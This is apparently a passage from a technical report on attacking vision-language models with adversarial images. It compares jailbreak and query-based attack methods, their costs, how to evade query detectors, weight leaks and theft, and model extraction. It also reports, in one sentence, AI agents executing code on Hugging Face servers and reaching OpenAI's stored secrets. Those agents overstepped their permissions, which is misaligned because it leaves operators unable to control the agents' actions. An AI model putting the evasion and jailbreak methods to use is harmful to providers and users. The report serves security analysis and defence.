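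The judge's verdict was also only yes or no, so a vague answer that broke the rules could count as much as a complete set of working instructions. The researchers measured how fluent the answers were, but they acknowledge that fluency doesn't show harmfulness. Schaeffer and colleagues, who rated answers by how useful they were to someone with a harmful goal, might have scored the same answers much lower.

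FigStep is a weak baseline because providers have had time to train their models against it. The published comparison also gives no figures for how these closed models respond to the plain request without an attack, so we know how much the new images raised the success rate over FigStep's, but not how much they raised it over the plain request.

In the GPT-5.6 figures, the 13 categories also rank in exactly the same order by success rate under both attacks. An exact match is surprising, because most of the rates varied by three to six points from run to run and some neighbouring categories differ by only a tenth of a point. A similar order would make sense, since GPT-5.6 presumably guards some subjects better than others. Another team should repeat these tests before anyone relies on the precise numbers.

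### Comparing closed models with white-box results

*Jailbreak Connectivity* also reports that an attacker with the weights succeeded 84.01% of the time on Qwen3-VL-8B, 85.77% on InternVL3.5-8B and 97.95% on Gemma 3 12B. Plain text requests succeeded about 5% of the time on each. If both rates were the same for the closed models, the protection from withholding their weights would be between 0.53 and 0.60 for GPT-5.6 and between 0.47 and 0.55 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

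This is a rough measure, because S_without and S_with come from different models. OpenAI and Google may have trained their models to refuse more firmly than the open ones do, and they may run separate filters on inputs and outputs. Either would lower the success rate even for an attacker who had the weights, so the measure would overstate the protection that comes from withholding them.

For two of the open models we can make the comparison properly, with both rates from the same target:

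| Target | Plain request | Attack without its weights | Attack with its weights | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 5.0% | 70.0% | 85.8% | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.2% | 78.6% | 98.0% | 0.21 |

Withholding the weights of the two open models would have lowered the attack's success rate by only 16 and 19 points. The gap between the white-box rates and the results on closed models is much larger, at 37 to 56 points. The published figures fit two explanations for the difference. The closed models may have better safety training and filters, or they may resemble Qwen3-VL-8B less than the two open models do, in which case withholding their weights does protect them more.

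White-box success rates also depend on the attack method and the perturbation budget. *Seeing No Evil* (Li, Ren and Zhu, April 2026) tested a new attack on several older open models. On Qwen-VL it succeeded 94.4% of the time, compared with 68.8% for an ordinary optimized image. With pixel changes limited to 8/255, the rates were 59.0% and 45.7%. An estimate of how much protection withholding the weights provides will therefore be too low if it is based on a weak white-box attack.

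Li and colleagues also measured attention inside the attacked models. Successful images reduced attention to the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, by about 80%. The images seem to have kept the models from processing their safety rules, rather than outweighing those rules. Nobody can measure attention from a closed model's answers, so withholding the weights prevents attackers from making this kind of diagnosis as well as from computing the gradient. However, these were old models with known weaknesses, so the result is little evidence of how current products would respond.

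### Five tries instead of one

A success rate of 42% sounds like a model that resists more often than not. But someone who jailbreaks a chatbot can usually try again. If p is the chance of success on each try and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.42 and n = 5, this gives 1 − 0.58⁵, or about 93%.

The share of requests that succeed at least once in five tries is probably below 93%, because tries aren't independent when some requests are harder than others. At the extreme, if the attack always worked on 42% of requests and never on the rest, five tries would still succeed on only 42%. The published rates for GPT-5.6 are averages over five runs, so they don't show where the share falls between 42% and 93%.

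We can partly correct the estimate by applying the formula to each of the 13 categories separately and averaging the results, which gives a success rate of about 89% within five tries. The rate is 65% for political lobbying and 99% for privacy violations. Requests within a category also differ, and accounting for that would lower the average further.

Along the straight line between two working images, the failures were clustered, so an attacker who tried several neighbouring images there could fail with all of them. Trying very different images would make the tries more independent. The provider's monitoring can also make later tries less likely to succeed.

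Retries matter less for most perception attacks. Someone who plants an altered picture on a website may get only one chance to fool an agent and may never learn whether it worked, so the single-try success rate is the relevant one. But someone who uploads pictures to a content filter can see which ones it accepts and try again, much as a jailbreaker can.

### Why an attack failed

An outsider who uploads an image sees only the text that comes back. If an image jailbreak fails, the product may have resized the image and destroyed the optimized pattern, or its encoder may have responded differently from the surrogate's. The model may also have processed the pattern as intended and still refused, or a separate filter may have blocked the request or the answer. Several of these causes produce much the same refusal.

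The effect of a leak would depend on why the attack failed. If the surrogate was too different from the target model, stolen weights might raise the success rate to the white-box level. If a separate filter stopped the attack, the model's weights alone wouldn't get the attacker past it. A company therefore can't tell from a failed upload whether its secret weights or its other safeguards were responsible. Its engineers could find out by repeating the attack with the filters off, and then again with the weights.

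Perception attacks raise fewer of these doubts, because a request to describe a photograph shouldn't trigger a refusal. But when an attack fails, we still can't tell whether the encoder was robust to the change or the image processing removed it. Jia and colleagues tested some ways of cleaning images before they reach the model, which weakened the attack but usually didn't stop it.

The name of a model may not identify exactly which system was tested. Jia and colleagues tested three versions of GPT-5.6, and IAU-FOA's success rate differed by almost six points between them. *Jailbreak Connectivity* names its target only as "GPT-5.6", without specifying the version. Researchers also usually send images through the API, where the provider may apply different filters from those in its consumer app. Companies that build on the model may add their own filters.

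Results for one generation don't necessarily hold for the next, as the changes from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 and from Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.7 Flash show. The researchers ran the jailbreak tests after OpenAI had released GPT-6, but they used it as the judge, not as a target.

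## Query experiments: attacking through the interface without gradients

An attacker who can't compute a gradient can still change a pixel, send the image to the model and observe how the output changes. Published attacks of this kind need from about 20 to hundreds of thousands of queries, and changing one pixel at a time would need hundreds of millions. The number depends mostly on what the interface returns and what the attacker wants to achieve.

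### Three ways to replace a gradient

The most direct method is finite differences. The attacker measures the loss L for an image x, raises one colour value by a small amount h, and measures again:

slope for value i ≈ [ L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x) ] / h

Here eᵢ is 1 at colour value i and 0 everywhere else. A 512 by 512 image has 786,432 colour values, so repeating this over the 500 steps that a white-box jailbreak can take would need about 393 million queries.

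Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, estimate that a query with a small image costs $0.00127 on GPT-5. At that price the attack would cost roughly $500,000, and at one query per second it would take more than 12 years. With an image of 224 by 224 pixels, it would cost about $96,000. Both costs would probably be higher in practice, because the loss for a jailbreak usually sums over many requests and each needs its own query.

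A cheaper method changes every colour value at once. It draws a random pattern Δ, adds a little of it to the image, subtracts the same amount from the image, and compares the two losses:

ĝᵢ = [ L(x + hΔ) − L(x − hΔ) ] / (2hΔᵢ)

This takes two queries however large the image is, but the estimate is very noisy. The two losses differ because of all 786,432 changes together, and the formula credits the whole difference to each of them. If every Δᵢ is +1 or −1 and h is small, the estimate for value i is

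ĝᵢ ≈ gᵢ + (the sum of gⱼΔⱼ/Δᵢ over all other values j),

where g is the true gradient. The sum averages zero, but if the slopes are similar in size, it is typically √786,431, or about 887, times as large as gᵢ. One estimate then gets the direction right for about 50.05% of the colour values. Over thousands of steps the errors tend to cancel and the tiny advantage adds up.

Both methods need the interface to return a number, which for a jailbreak is the probability of a particular harmful answer. Chat windows never show this probability. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's interface for developers returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, and that some other companies returned none. When a model is about to refuse, the first word of a harmful answer may not be among the top 20.

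Decision-only attacks need just the model's final decision, such as the label it gives a picture. They turn a series of yes-or-no answers into a distance:

g(d) = the smallest r > 0 for which F(x + r·d) ≠ y

F is the label the model returns, y is the original label, and d is a pattern of +1s and −1s. The attacker finds the distance r by repeatedly halving the range, and eight queries are enough to locate it to within one colour level out of 256. The attacker then changes d and keeps the change if r shrinks.

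This works for labels because enough noise will make almost any label wrong, so the attacker can start from a mislabeled image and shrink the changes. Jailbreaks lack such a starting point because noise rarely makes a model comply. If every nearby image also gets a refusal, the attacker has no distance to measure. *Jailbreak Connectivity* avoided the problem by training classifiers on the target's answers instead.

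### Random directions on open models

In *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*, Guan, Jin and Wang (2026) used a version of the random-direction method called ZO-SPSA for jailbreaks. They tested it on three open models, MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA, and treated them as black boxes by never computing a gradient. With no limit on pixel changes, human graders judged that the images succeeded on 83% of AdvBench requests for InstructBLIP after 10.3 hours of optimization, 73% for LLaVA after 19.4 hours and 60% for MiniGPT-4 after 29.5 hours. They don't report success rates without an attack for this test.

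They also compared ZO-SPSA with Qi and colleagues' white-box attack on MiniGPT-4. These are average success rates over four categories of harmful instructions:

| Limit on pixel changes | White-box attack (%) | ZO-SPSA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 16/255 | 62.6 | 60.0 |
| 32/255 | 76.3 | 65.7 |
| 64/255 | 74.2 | 80.5 |
| None | 79.2 | 77.5 |

With large changes to the image, the query attack, ZO-SPSA, did about as well as the white-box one. However, the set has only 40 instructions, and the two attacks seem to have had different graders. GPT-4o graded the answers to ZO-SPSA, while the white-box rates match those Qi and colleagues got by grading answers by hand.

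A larger test used 1,225 sentence openings and scored both attacks with the same toxicity classifier. With no limit on changes to the image, ZO-SPSA did worse than the white-box attack on MiniGPT-4 (54.1% toxic against 66.0%) but better on InstructBLIP (64.0% against 55.7%) and LLaVA (60.1% against 50.6%). Athalye and colleagues list a query attack beating a white-box one as a warning sign, and the most likely explanation here is that the white-box attack was too weak.

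It is also unclear how much the target's own answers helped. The best images that Guan and colleagues made by querying LLaVA led it to produce toxic text 61.4% of the time. Images they made by querying the other two models worked on LLaVA 61.5% and 61.6% of the time. The pattern was the same on InstructBLIP. Querying the target itself gave a clear advantage only on MiniGPT-4, where the difference was about 6 points. These old models may produce toxic text in response to many kinds of disturbed image. A test with random noise would have helped to settle this.

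The search took 50,000 steps, compared with 5,000 for the white-box attack, and the loss fluctuated within a range instead of falling steadily. More queries didn't reliably produce a more effective image. In one variation on MiniGPT-4, the toxicity rate was 54.0% after 10,000 steps, 36.0% after 30,000 and 47.2% after 40,000.

An attacker would have trouble repeating this on a commercial product. The attack takes 800,000 measurements in all, with two for each of eight target answers at every step. These would cost only about $1,000 at the GPT-5 price, but the measurement isn't available for GPT-5. The changes to the image are also too small. Guan and colleagues set h to 0.0001, while one colour level is about 0.0039 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary image file stores whole levels, so saving the image would round the change away. Larger changes would survive but give a cruder estimate of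 the slope.

### When the interface returns only text

An attacker who gets only text from a model can ask it how confident it is. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, first asked an open model to rate from 1 to 100 how confident it was that a picture contained a dog. This failed because the model nearly always answered 0, 5 or 95, which hid any small improvement. It worked better to show the model two versions of the picture and ask which was less likely to contain the dog. The attack changes a random square of the image, asks for a comparison, and keeps the change if the model picks the changed version as less likely to contain the dog.

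They tried this on 57 photographs, with up to 1,000 queries each and changes of up to 32/255. An attack succeeded if the model then denied that the picture contained its main object. For comparison, they ran an attack guided by token probabilities on the models that reveal them, and a transfer attack using three versions of CLIP. The last column starts from the transferred image and improves it with comparisons:

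| Model | Queries, text only (%) | Queries, token probabilities (%) | Transfer only (%) | Transfer, then text queries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.3 | 93.0 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.0 | 96.5 | 68.4 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.4 | 82.5 | 75.5 | 77.2 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 26.3 | 45.6 | 57.9 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 28.1 | 10.5 | 63.2 | 70.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8 | 87.7 | 92.9 | 94.7 |
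| GPT-5 mini | 35.1 | not available | 71.9 | 80.7 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6 | not available | 35.1 | 59.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0 | not available | 49.1 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3 | not available | 31.6 | 64.9 |

Tests on GPT-4o mini provide a rare measurement of how much hiding probabilities protects a model. When the attacker could see only the model's text, the attack's success rate fell from 87.7% to 50.8%. When the attack started from a transferred image, the rate fell only from 98.2% to 94.7%.

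Hiding probabilities may also protect less as models improve. It almost stopped the attack on the smallest Qwen model, which always chose the first picture even when the researchers swapped the two, but was much less effective on the largest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack this way. The Claude results don't fully fit this pattern, since the small Haiku 3.5 was more vulnerable than Opus 4.

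Making a model overlook an object is a modest goal, and the changes to the images weren't always subtle. In one example, GPT-5 mini's explanation for its choice cited a purple square covering the fish. Some of these successes may therefore come from hiding the object rather than from making the model misidentify it. Zhang and colleagues had better evidence from a harder test, in which the attack had to make the model report a different object they had chosen. On GPT-5 mini, the comparisons raised the success rate from 70.1% to 79.0%.

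Their jailbreaks and prompt injections altered only text, so they don't show whether comparisons could guide an image jailbreak. The attacker would have to ask which of two images brings the model closer to breaking its rules. GPT-4o mini refused to answer that kind of question about text jailbreaks, so the attacker got no signal.

### Decision-only attacks on labelling services

Image-labelling services give much simpler answers than VLMs. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked four commercial services using nothing but the top label. They compared their method with ADBA, the strongest earlier attack of this type in their tests, at a limit of 0.05, or about 13/255:

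| Service | ADBA: success (%) | ADBA: average queries | New attack: success (%) | New attack: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83 | 105 | 100 | 20 |
| Google Cloud Vision | 53 | 28 | 100 | 19 |
| Tencent | 33 | 26 | 75 | 20 |
| Baidu | 65 | 26 | 90 | 20 |

The averages count only successful attacks. At twice the limit, the new attack succeeded at least 97% of the time on every service, using about 16 queries.

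Twenty yes-or-no answers contain far too little information to reconstruct a gradient. The attack can succeed with so few because its first guess is good. Liu and colleagues found that classifiers tend to be most sensitive to the kinds of pattern, from coarse to fine, that vary most in ordinary photographs. An attacker can measure that variation in the photograph itself without sending a query. On a standard open classifier, a version of the attack with a preset pattern size succeeded 37% of the time within ten queries.

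The goal was easy, though, because any wrong top label counts, and a service with thousands of overlapping labels may switch between two reasonable ones. Liu and colleagues also tested a large version of CLIP as a classifier, which is closer to a VLM's encoder. The attack succeeded on 39.5% of pictures within 50 queries, 67.5% within 500 and 98.0% within 15,000. If a provider uses a labelling model as a content filter, withholding the weights offers little protection against someone who only wants the filter to miss something.

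### VISTA: asking the target where to look

VISTA, an attack by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, has the harder goal of making a closed VLM describe a picture the attacker has chosen. It uses the model's answers to find which parts of a photograph matter most to the model, rather than to estimate a gradient.

VISTA covers 40 parts of the photograph, one at a time, with a small grey square. For each version, it asks the model for a plain description, then asks two more questions to test how easily the model accepts the chosen picture's subject. With one query for the uncovered photograph, the total is 3 × 40 + 1 = 121 queries. VISTA allots a larger share of the pixel changes to regions where the answers change most, within an overall limit of 16/255. The attacker then computes the changes on eight public encoders, as in an ordinary transfer attack.

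A second version puts the same 121 questions to Qwen3-VL, an open model on the attacker's own computer, and sends the target nothing. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested both on 100 pairs of pictures, alongside several earlier attacks:

| Attack | Queries to the target | GPT-5 (%) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, query version | 800 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| M-Attack | 0 | 96 | 81 | 9 |
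| FOA-Attack | 0 | 92 | 84 | 20 |
| VISTA, asking Qwen3-VL | 0 | 93 | 81 | 64 |
| VISTA, asking the target | 121 | 97 | 85 | 70 |

The queries cost an estimated $0.15 per image on GPT-5 and $0.21 on each of the other two models. Halving the number of queries to 61 lowered the success rates to 90%, 79% and 59%, while tripling it to 361 made almost no difference.

AttackVLM, an older method that estimates gradients from the target's answers, never succeeded more than 2% of the time with the same number of queries as VISTA. The comparison makes VISTA's use of queries look better than it is, because AttackVLM computed its starting image on only one version of CLIP. M-Attack used a group of encoders and reached 96% on GPT-5 without any queries. Most of VISTA's success on GPT-5 and Gemini evidently comes from transfer.

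On Claude, VISTA's success rate fell from 70% to 19% without information about where to concentrate the changes. The attacker didn't have to get that information from Claude, since using Qwen3-VL's answers instead gave a 64% success rate. Across the three models, asking the target rather than Qwen3-VL added only 4 to 6 percentage points, and with 100 pairs of pictures, gains that small could be due to chance.

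The headline success rates also depend on a lenient threshold. An attack counted as a success if a judge model rated the similarity of the two descriptions at 0.3 or higher, whereas Jia and colleagues required 0.5. At 0.5, the version that queries the target succeeded 69% of the time on GPT-5, 59% on Gemini and 31% on Claude, and at 0.7 the rates were 45%, 40% and 11%. The 0.3 threshold has some support, since three people who judged 300 answers from the zero-query version agreed with its verdict in 93.7% of cases. But Jia and colleagues' IAU-FOA reached 74.4% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the 0.5 threshold with no queries. Their pictures and instructions were different, but better surrogates seem to help more than 121 queries to the target.

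Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also uploaded 100 images from the zero-query version through the ordinary web pages of the three products, and 92% worked. The main test averaged 79%, so they may have chosen images that had already succeeded. The result still shows that any processing the consumer products apply to uploaded images doesn't reliably remove the attack.

### A loss from the fine-tuning service

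Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model on the company's servers. The service reports a training loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from the desired ones. This loss is close to the number that users can't see in a chat window.

Labunets and colleagues used it against Google's Gemini models. They requested fine-tuning so slight that the model hardly changed, and treated the reported loss as a measurement of the original model. The loss then guided a search for text that made prompt injections more effective:

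| Model | Original injection (%) | Search with random numbers (%) | Search with the reported loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5 | 61.3 | 82.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5 | 43.8 | 65.3 |

The middle column shows the results of the same search with random numbers in place of the loss. About half of the improvement therefore came from trying many variations, and the loss itself added around 21 points. Each attack used 90 fine-tuning jobs and took about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro or 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Google didn't charge for the jobs, and all the attacks together cost under $10.

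Google responded in April 2025 by blocking such slight fine-tuning and reporting losses only for groups of at least four examples. OpenAI had introduced its own minimum around January, for reasons Labunets and colleagues don't know. They doubt that restrictions like these can fully solve the problem, because honest customers also need fine control and detailed feedback. They don't report repeating the attack after Google's change, so the effect of that change is unmeasured.

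The same signal could in principle guide an image jailbreak, because ZO-SPSA needs this kind of loss. Jobs on Gemini took 10 to 40 minutes, so 50,000 steps in sequence would take at least 347 days. An attacker could shorten this by testing hundreds of random patterns in each job, which would give a less noisy gradient estimate and require fewer steps.

The service would also have to accept images. OpenAI's *Introducing vision to the fine-tuning API* (2024) announced image fine-tuning for GPT-4o, but a note added in May 2026 says the company is winding down the platform and has closed it to new users. Existing customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027, according to *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on the company's developer forum. The shutdown removes one possible source of this signal, though other companies may still offer one.

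### What a provider can do about queries

A provider can slow an attacker down by limiting how many queries an account may send. Suppose the limit is 1,000 a day and every query costs as much as VISTA's on GPT-5:

| Method | What the interface must return | Queries per image | Cost | Time for one account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite differences, 500 steps | Probability of a chosen answer | 393 million | $500,000 | over 1,000 years |
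| ZO-SPSA | Probability of a chosen answer | 800,000 | $1,000 | 2.2 years |
| Comparing two images | Text | up to 1,000 | $1.27 | 1 day |
| VISTA, asking the target | Text | 121 | $0.15 | 3 hours |
| Decision-only labelling attack | A label | about 20 | $0.03 | 30 minutes |
| VISTA, asking Qwen3-VL | Nothing | 0 | $0 | none |

A limit like this would stop the methods that estimate a gradient but barely affect the rest. The only jailbreak attacks are also in the first two rows, so rate limits and hidden probabilities together give real protection against jailbreaks. A provider could hardly set a limit low enough to stop a 121-query attack without losing ordinary customers.

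There is little evidence on how well limits and account bans work in practice. Labunets and colleagues never reached a rate limit on fine-tuning jobs, although running several at once from one account slowed them down. They point out that an attacker could spread the work over several accounts with free trial credit. A ban would do little to stop such an attacker, but it would do more if opening an account required a payment or proof of identity.

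Providers can also try to detect query attacks, which typically send many slightly different versions of one image. Zhang and colleagues suggest watching for this pattern. Their own method would be conspicuous because it sends up to 1,000 queries, each containing two nearly identical images. A detector called Blacklight stores a fingerprint of every image and raises an alarm when too many recent fingerprints overlap.

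Liu and colleagues tested Blacklight on an open classifier, with up to 100 queries per attack. It detected five of six older attacks every time and the sixth 95% of the time, usually within about ten queries. It detected their own attack in 76.5% of cases. After they adapted the attack so that its queries looked less alike, Blacklight never detected it, and the attack succeeded on 43% of the pictures.

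Most of the text defences that Nasr and colleagues tested failed in the same way. A provider can use more information than Blacklight does, including the account, the timing and the questions sent with the images. But it also has to avoid blocking honest customers who upload ten versions of a logo or a hundred frames of a video.

Detection would probably work better against attackers who use published tools unchanged, and VISTA's grey squares on a single photograph look easy to detect. But an attacker who expected to be caught could switch to the version that queries Qwen3-VL. That would lower the success rate by 4 to 6 points, and the provider would see nothing until the finished image arrived.

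## The record of leaked, stolen and released weights

The protection measured so far lasts only while the weights stay secret. If they get out, attackers can compute exact gradients, and S_without rises to S_with. The weights of at least two well-known models have gotten out since 2023.

### Leaks by people who had permission

In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for them. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that someone soon posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta that its vetting seemed minimal and that the full model had appeared online within days (Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

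In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared on 4chan. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral AI, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it, VentureBeat reports. Miqu was an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2. It still did at least as well as Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time, in most early user tests, according to The Decoder.

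Whoever leaked Miqu had permission to use the model, and whoever leaked LLaMA probably did too. These leaks are therefore better evidence about the risk of giving customers or researchers a copy of the weights than about the risk of keeping every copy on the company's own servers.

Miqu was also a quantized copy, meaning its weights had been rounded to save space. A rounded copy of a VLM might not give an attacker full white-box access. Lin and colleagues found that changing weights by as little as 0.0002 could stop an optimized image from working, and heavy rounding changes many weights by more than that. The attacker would probably need images made to tolerate such changes, unless the product ran on the same rounded weights.

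Some developers later publish weights they had kept private. In March 2024 xAI published the weights of Grok-1, four months after launching a chatbot based on it. The published version had not gone through chat training, so it was similar to the model in the product but not identical. Publishing a retired model's weights helps attackers if the current product still uses that model's encoder.

### Breaches in 2026

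The AI company breaches reported in 2026 mostly exposed code and passwords. In March, a packaging error led Anthropic to publish 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). AI agents running on OpenAI's models executed code on 41 servers at Hugging Face, which hosts open models. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times's *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026).

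The case closest to a theft of weights was at Mistral. In May, a group called TeamPCP stole 450 repositories of source code and training data, according to the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026). The group had planted malware in a software package to collect developers' passwords and access keys. The group advertised five gigabytes of material for no more than $25,000, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. Mistral confirmed that the attackers had accessed a code management system but said its research environments and hosted services were unaffected. When similar code went on sale in September, Mistral denied a second breach, according to Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*.

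Stolen code can help an image attacker even without the weights. It might show exactly how a product resizes images or which encoder the developer started from. If that encoder is public, the attacker moves from black-box to grey-box access.

### How hard weights are to steal

The US research organization RAND (2024) interviewed more than 30 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* and listed 38 ways to steal a model. The methods range from exploiting outdated software to bribery and military takeover, and attackers have used the vast majority of them against real systems. One method is to plant malicious code in software that the target installs, which is how TeamPCP got into Mistral. Another is to find an extra copy of the weights that the security team has forgotten or protects less well.

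RAND also defined five security levels by the kind of attacker a company could usually stop:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | One of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Logs of access to sensitive data |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights stored only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying harder |
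| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network |

SL2 does not cover insiders, even though people with permission to access the weights are the likely source of both known leaks. In 2024 US prosecutors also charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets for two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

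RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5. Its experts disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's highest-priority operation. RAND did not rate individual companies, but many of the experts believed measures from the lower levels were already common.

The size of frontier models gives security teams some time to notice an unusual transfer of weights. RAND puts the weights in the terabytes, and copying one terabyte at one megabyte per second takes about 11.6 days. But *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) points out that a thief can compress the weights before sending them. Compressing a terabyte to a quarter of its size would cut the transfer to under three days.

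Perception attacks can work with the vision encoder alone, which is much smaller than the language model. Gemma 3's encoder has about 417 million parameters, which take up about 0.8 gigabytes at two bytes each. At the same speed, a thief could copy it in 14 minutes. Frontier models may use larger encoders, but the five gigabytes that TeamPCP advertised could have held about six of this size. A company that limits outgoing data to protect a terabyte of weights could therefore still lose the encoder.

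### Extracting weights through the interface

An attacker can also try to work out weights from a model's answers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) were the first to recover exact weights from commercial language models this way, though only those of the last layer.

This layer turns a vector g, the model's internal summary of everything it has read, into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

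z = W · g

W is an l by h table of numbers, where l is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and h is the number of entries in g. For the largest LLaMA model, l is 32,000 and h is 8,192. Each list of scores has l entries but depends on only h numbers. An attacker who collects more than h lists can therefore find h, because the extra lists are combinations of the earlier ones. On a small open model with h = 2,048, the number of independent lists stopped growing at 2,048.

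The same lists reveal W, though only in the form

W̃ = W · G,

where G is an unknown h-by-h matrix. Commercial interfaces did not return every score, but they did report probabilities for the top few tokens and let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues reconstructed the full lists from that.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovered the last layers of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers recovered only the hidden dimension, the size of the model's internal vectors, for under $200. They estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI had approved the extraction in advance, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

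The last layer is a small part of a model. In the largest LLaMA model it holds about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. It also gives an image attacker very little of the gradient. When the attacker wants one particular token next, the gradient for the image is

∇ₓL = Jᵀ · Wᵀ · (p − y).

Here p is the list of token probabilities, and y is 1 for the wanted token and 0 for all others. J records how each entry of g changes with each colour value in the image. For h = 8,192 and an image of 512 by 512 pixels, J has about 6.4 billion entries, and their values differ from image to image. Computing J requires the encoder, the connector and every other layer of the language model, none of which the attack recovers. Even the part that uses W is incomplete, because W̃ gives it in the coordinates of G, which are unknown.

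Researchers have extracted whole networks, but only small and simple ones. Carlini and colleagues explain that those methods fail on commercial language models because the models are far larger, contain components such as attention that the methods can't handle, and return answers with limited precision. Another obstacle is that words can't change in tiny steps. This should matter less for VLMs, because the colour values in an image can, but the other obstacles remain. Later in 2024, *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* listed only isolated components of large language models as stolen by researchers. RAND's experts disagreed about whether full extraction was very easy or obviously infeasible.

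Extraction is a more realistic threat to a product made mostly from public parts. Carlini and colleagues mention earlier work showing that an attacker could recover the private last layer of a model built on a public encoder. A company that kept a public VLM and retrained only the last layer would have almost no secret weights to protect.

### Distilled copies as surrogates

Distillation copies a model's behaviour without recovering its weights. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (Caixin Global, 2026). *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web) reports that the agencies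 also listed which US models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests.

China rejected the accusations the next day, Associated Press (2026) reported. Its embassy in Washington had responded to earlier accusations by saying that Beijing took intellectual property seriously, according to TechRadar. In July, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation and condemned only large-scale, covert copying, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). By then the administration had accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model.

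Distillation may also be getting cheaper. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that a flaw in how OpenAI's systems compress long conversations let researchers at the security firm Xint move reasoning from one model to another. Such reasoning is useful for training a copy of a model.

If these accusations are correct, anyone can download models that learned partly from closed ones. Moonshot, for example, published the weights of Kimi K3 in July. Such a model may still not be a good surrogate for image attacks.

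One reason for doubt is that distillation aims at what Carlini and colleagues call accuracy, which means performing as well as the target on a certain kind of task. An image attacker needs something closer to fidelity, where the copy gives the same output as the target for every input, including strange ones. Even close agreement on outputs is not enough, because the attacker uses slopes. Take a target f and a copy

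f̂(x) = f(x) + 0.001 · sin(10,000x).

The target and the copy never differ by more than 0.001, but their slopes can differ by as much as 10. An attacker who followed the copy's slope could easily move in the wrong direction for the target. A distilled copy also lacks the target's encoder and connector.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, distillation made jailbreaks transfer better between open models. *Jailbreak Connectivity* is closer to the case of images because it trains classifiers on a target's answers, which amounts to distilling one narrow part of the target's behaviour. The classifier that predicts refusals raised the attack success rate by 23 to 31 percentage points on two open models. An attacker may therefore benefit more from learning to predict when the target refuses than from copying everything it can do.

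That attack used Qwen3-VL-8B as its surrogate, and Qwen's developer, Alibaba, is one of the six accused companies. To find out whether distillation explains the 42% success rate on GPT-5.6, researchers would have to compare Qwen3-VL with a similar model that had never learned from GPT's answers. The higher rates on the two open models suggest that images made on Qwen3-VL can transfer without any copying of GPT.

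### What changes after a leak

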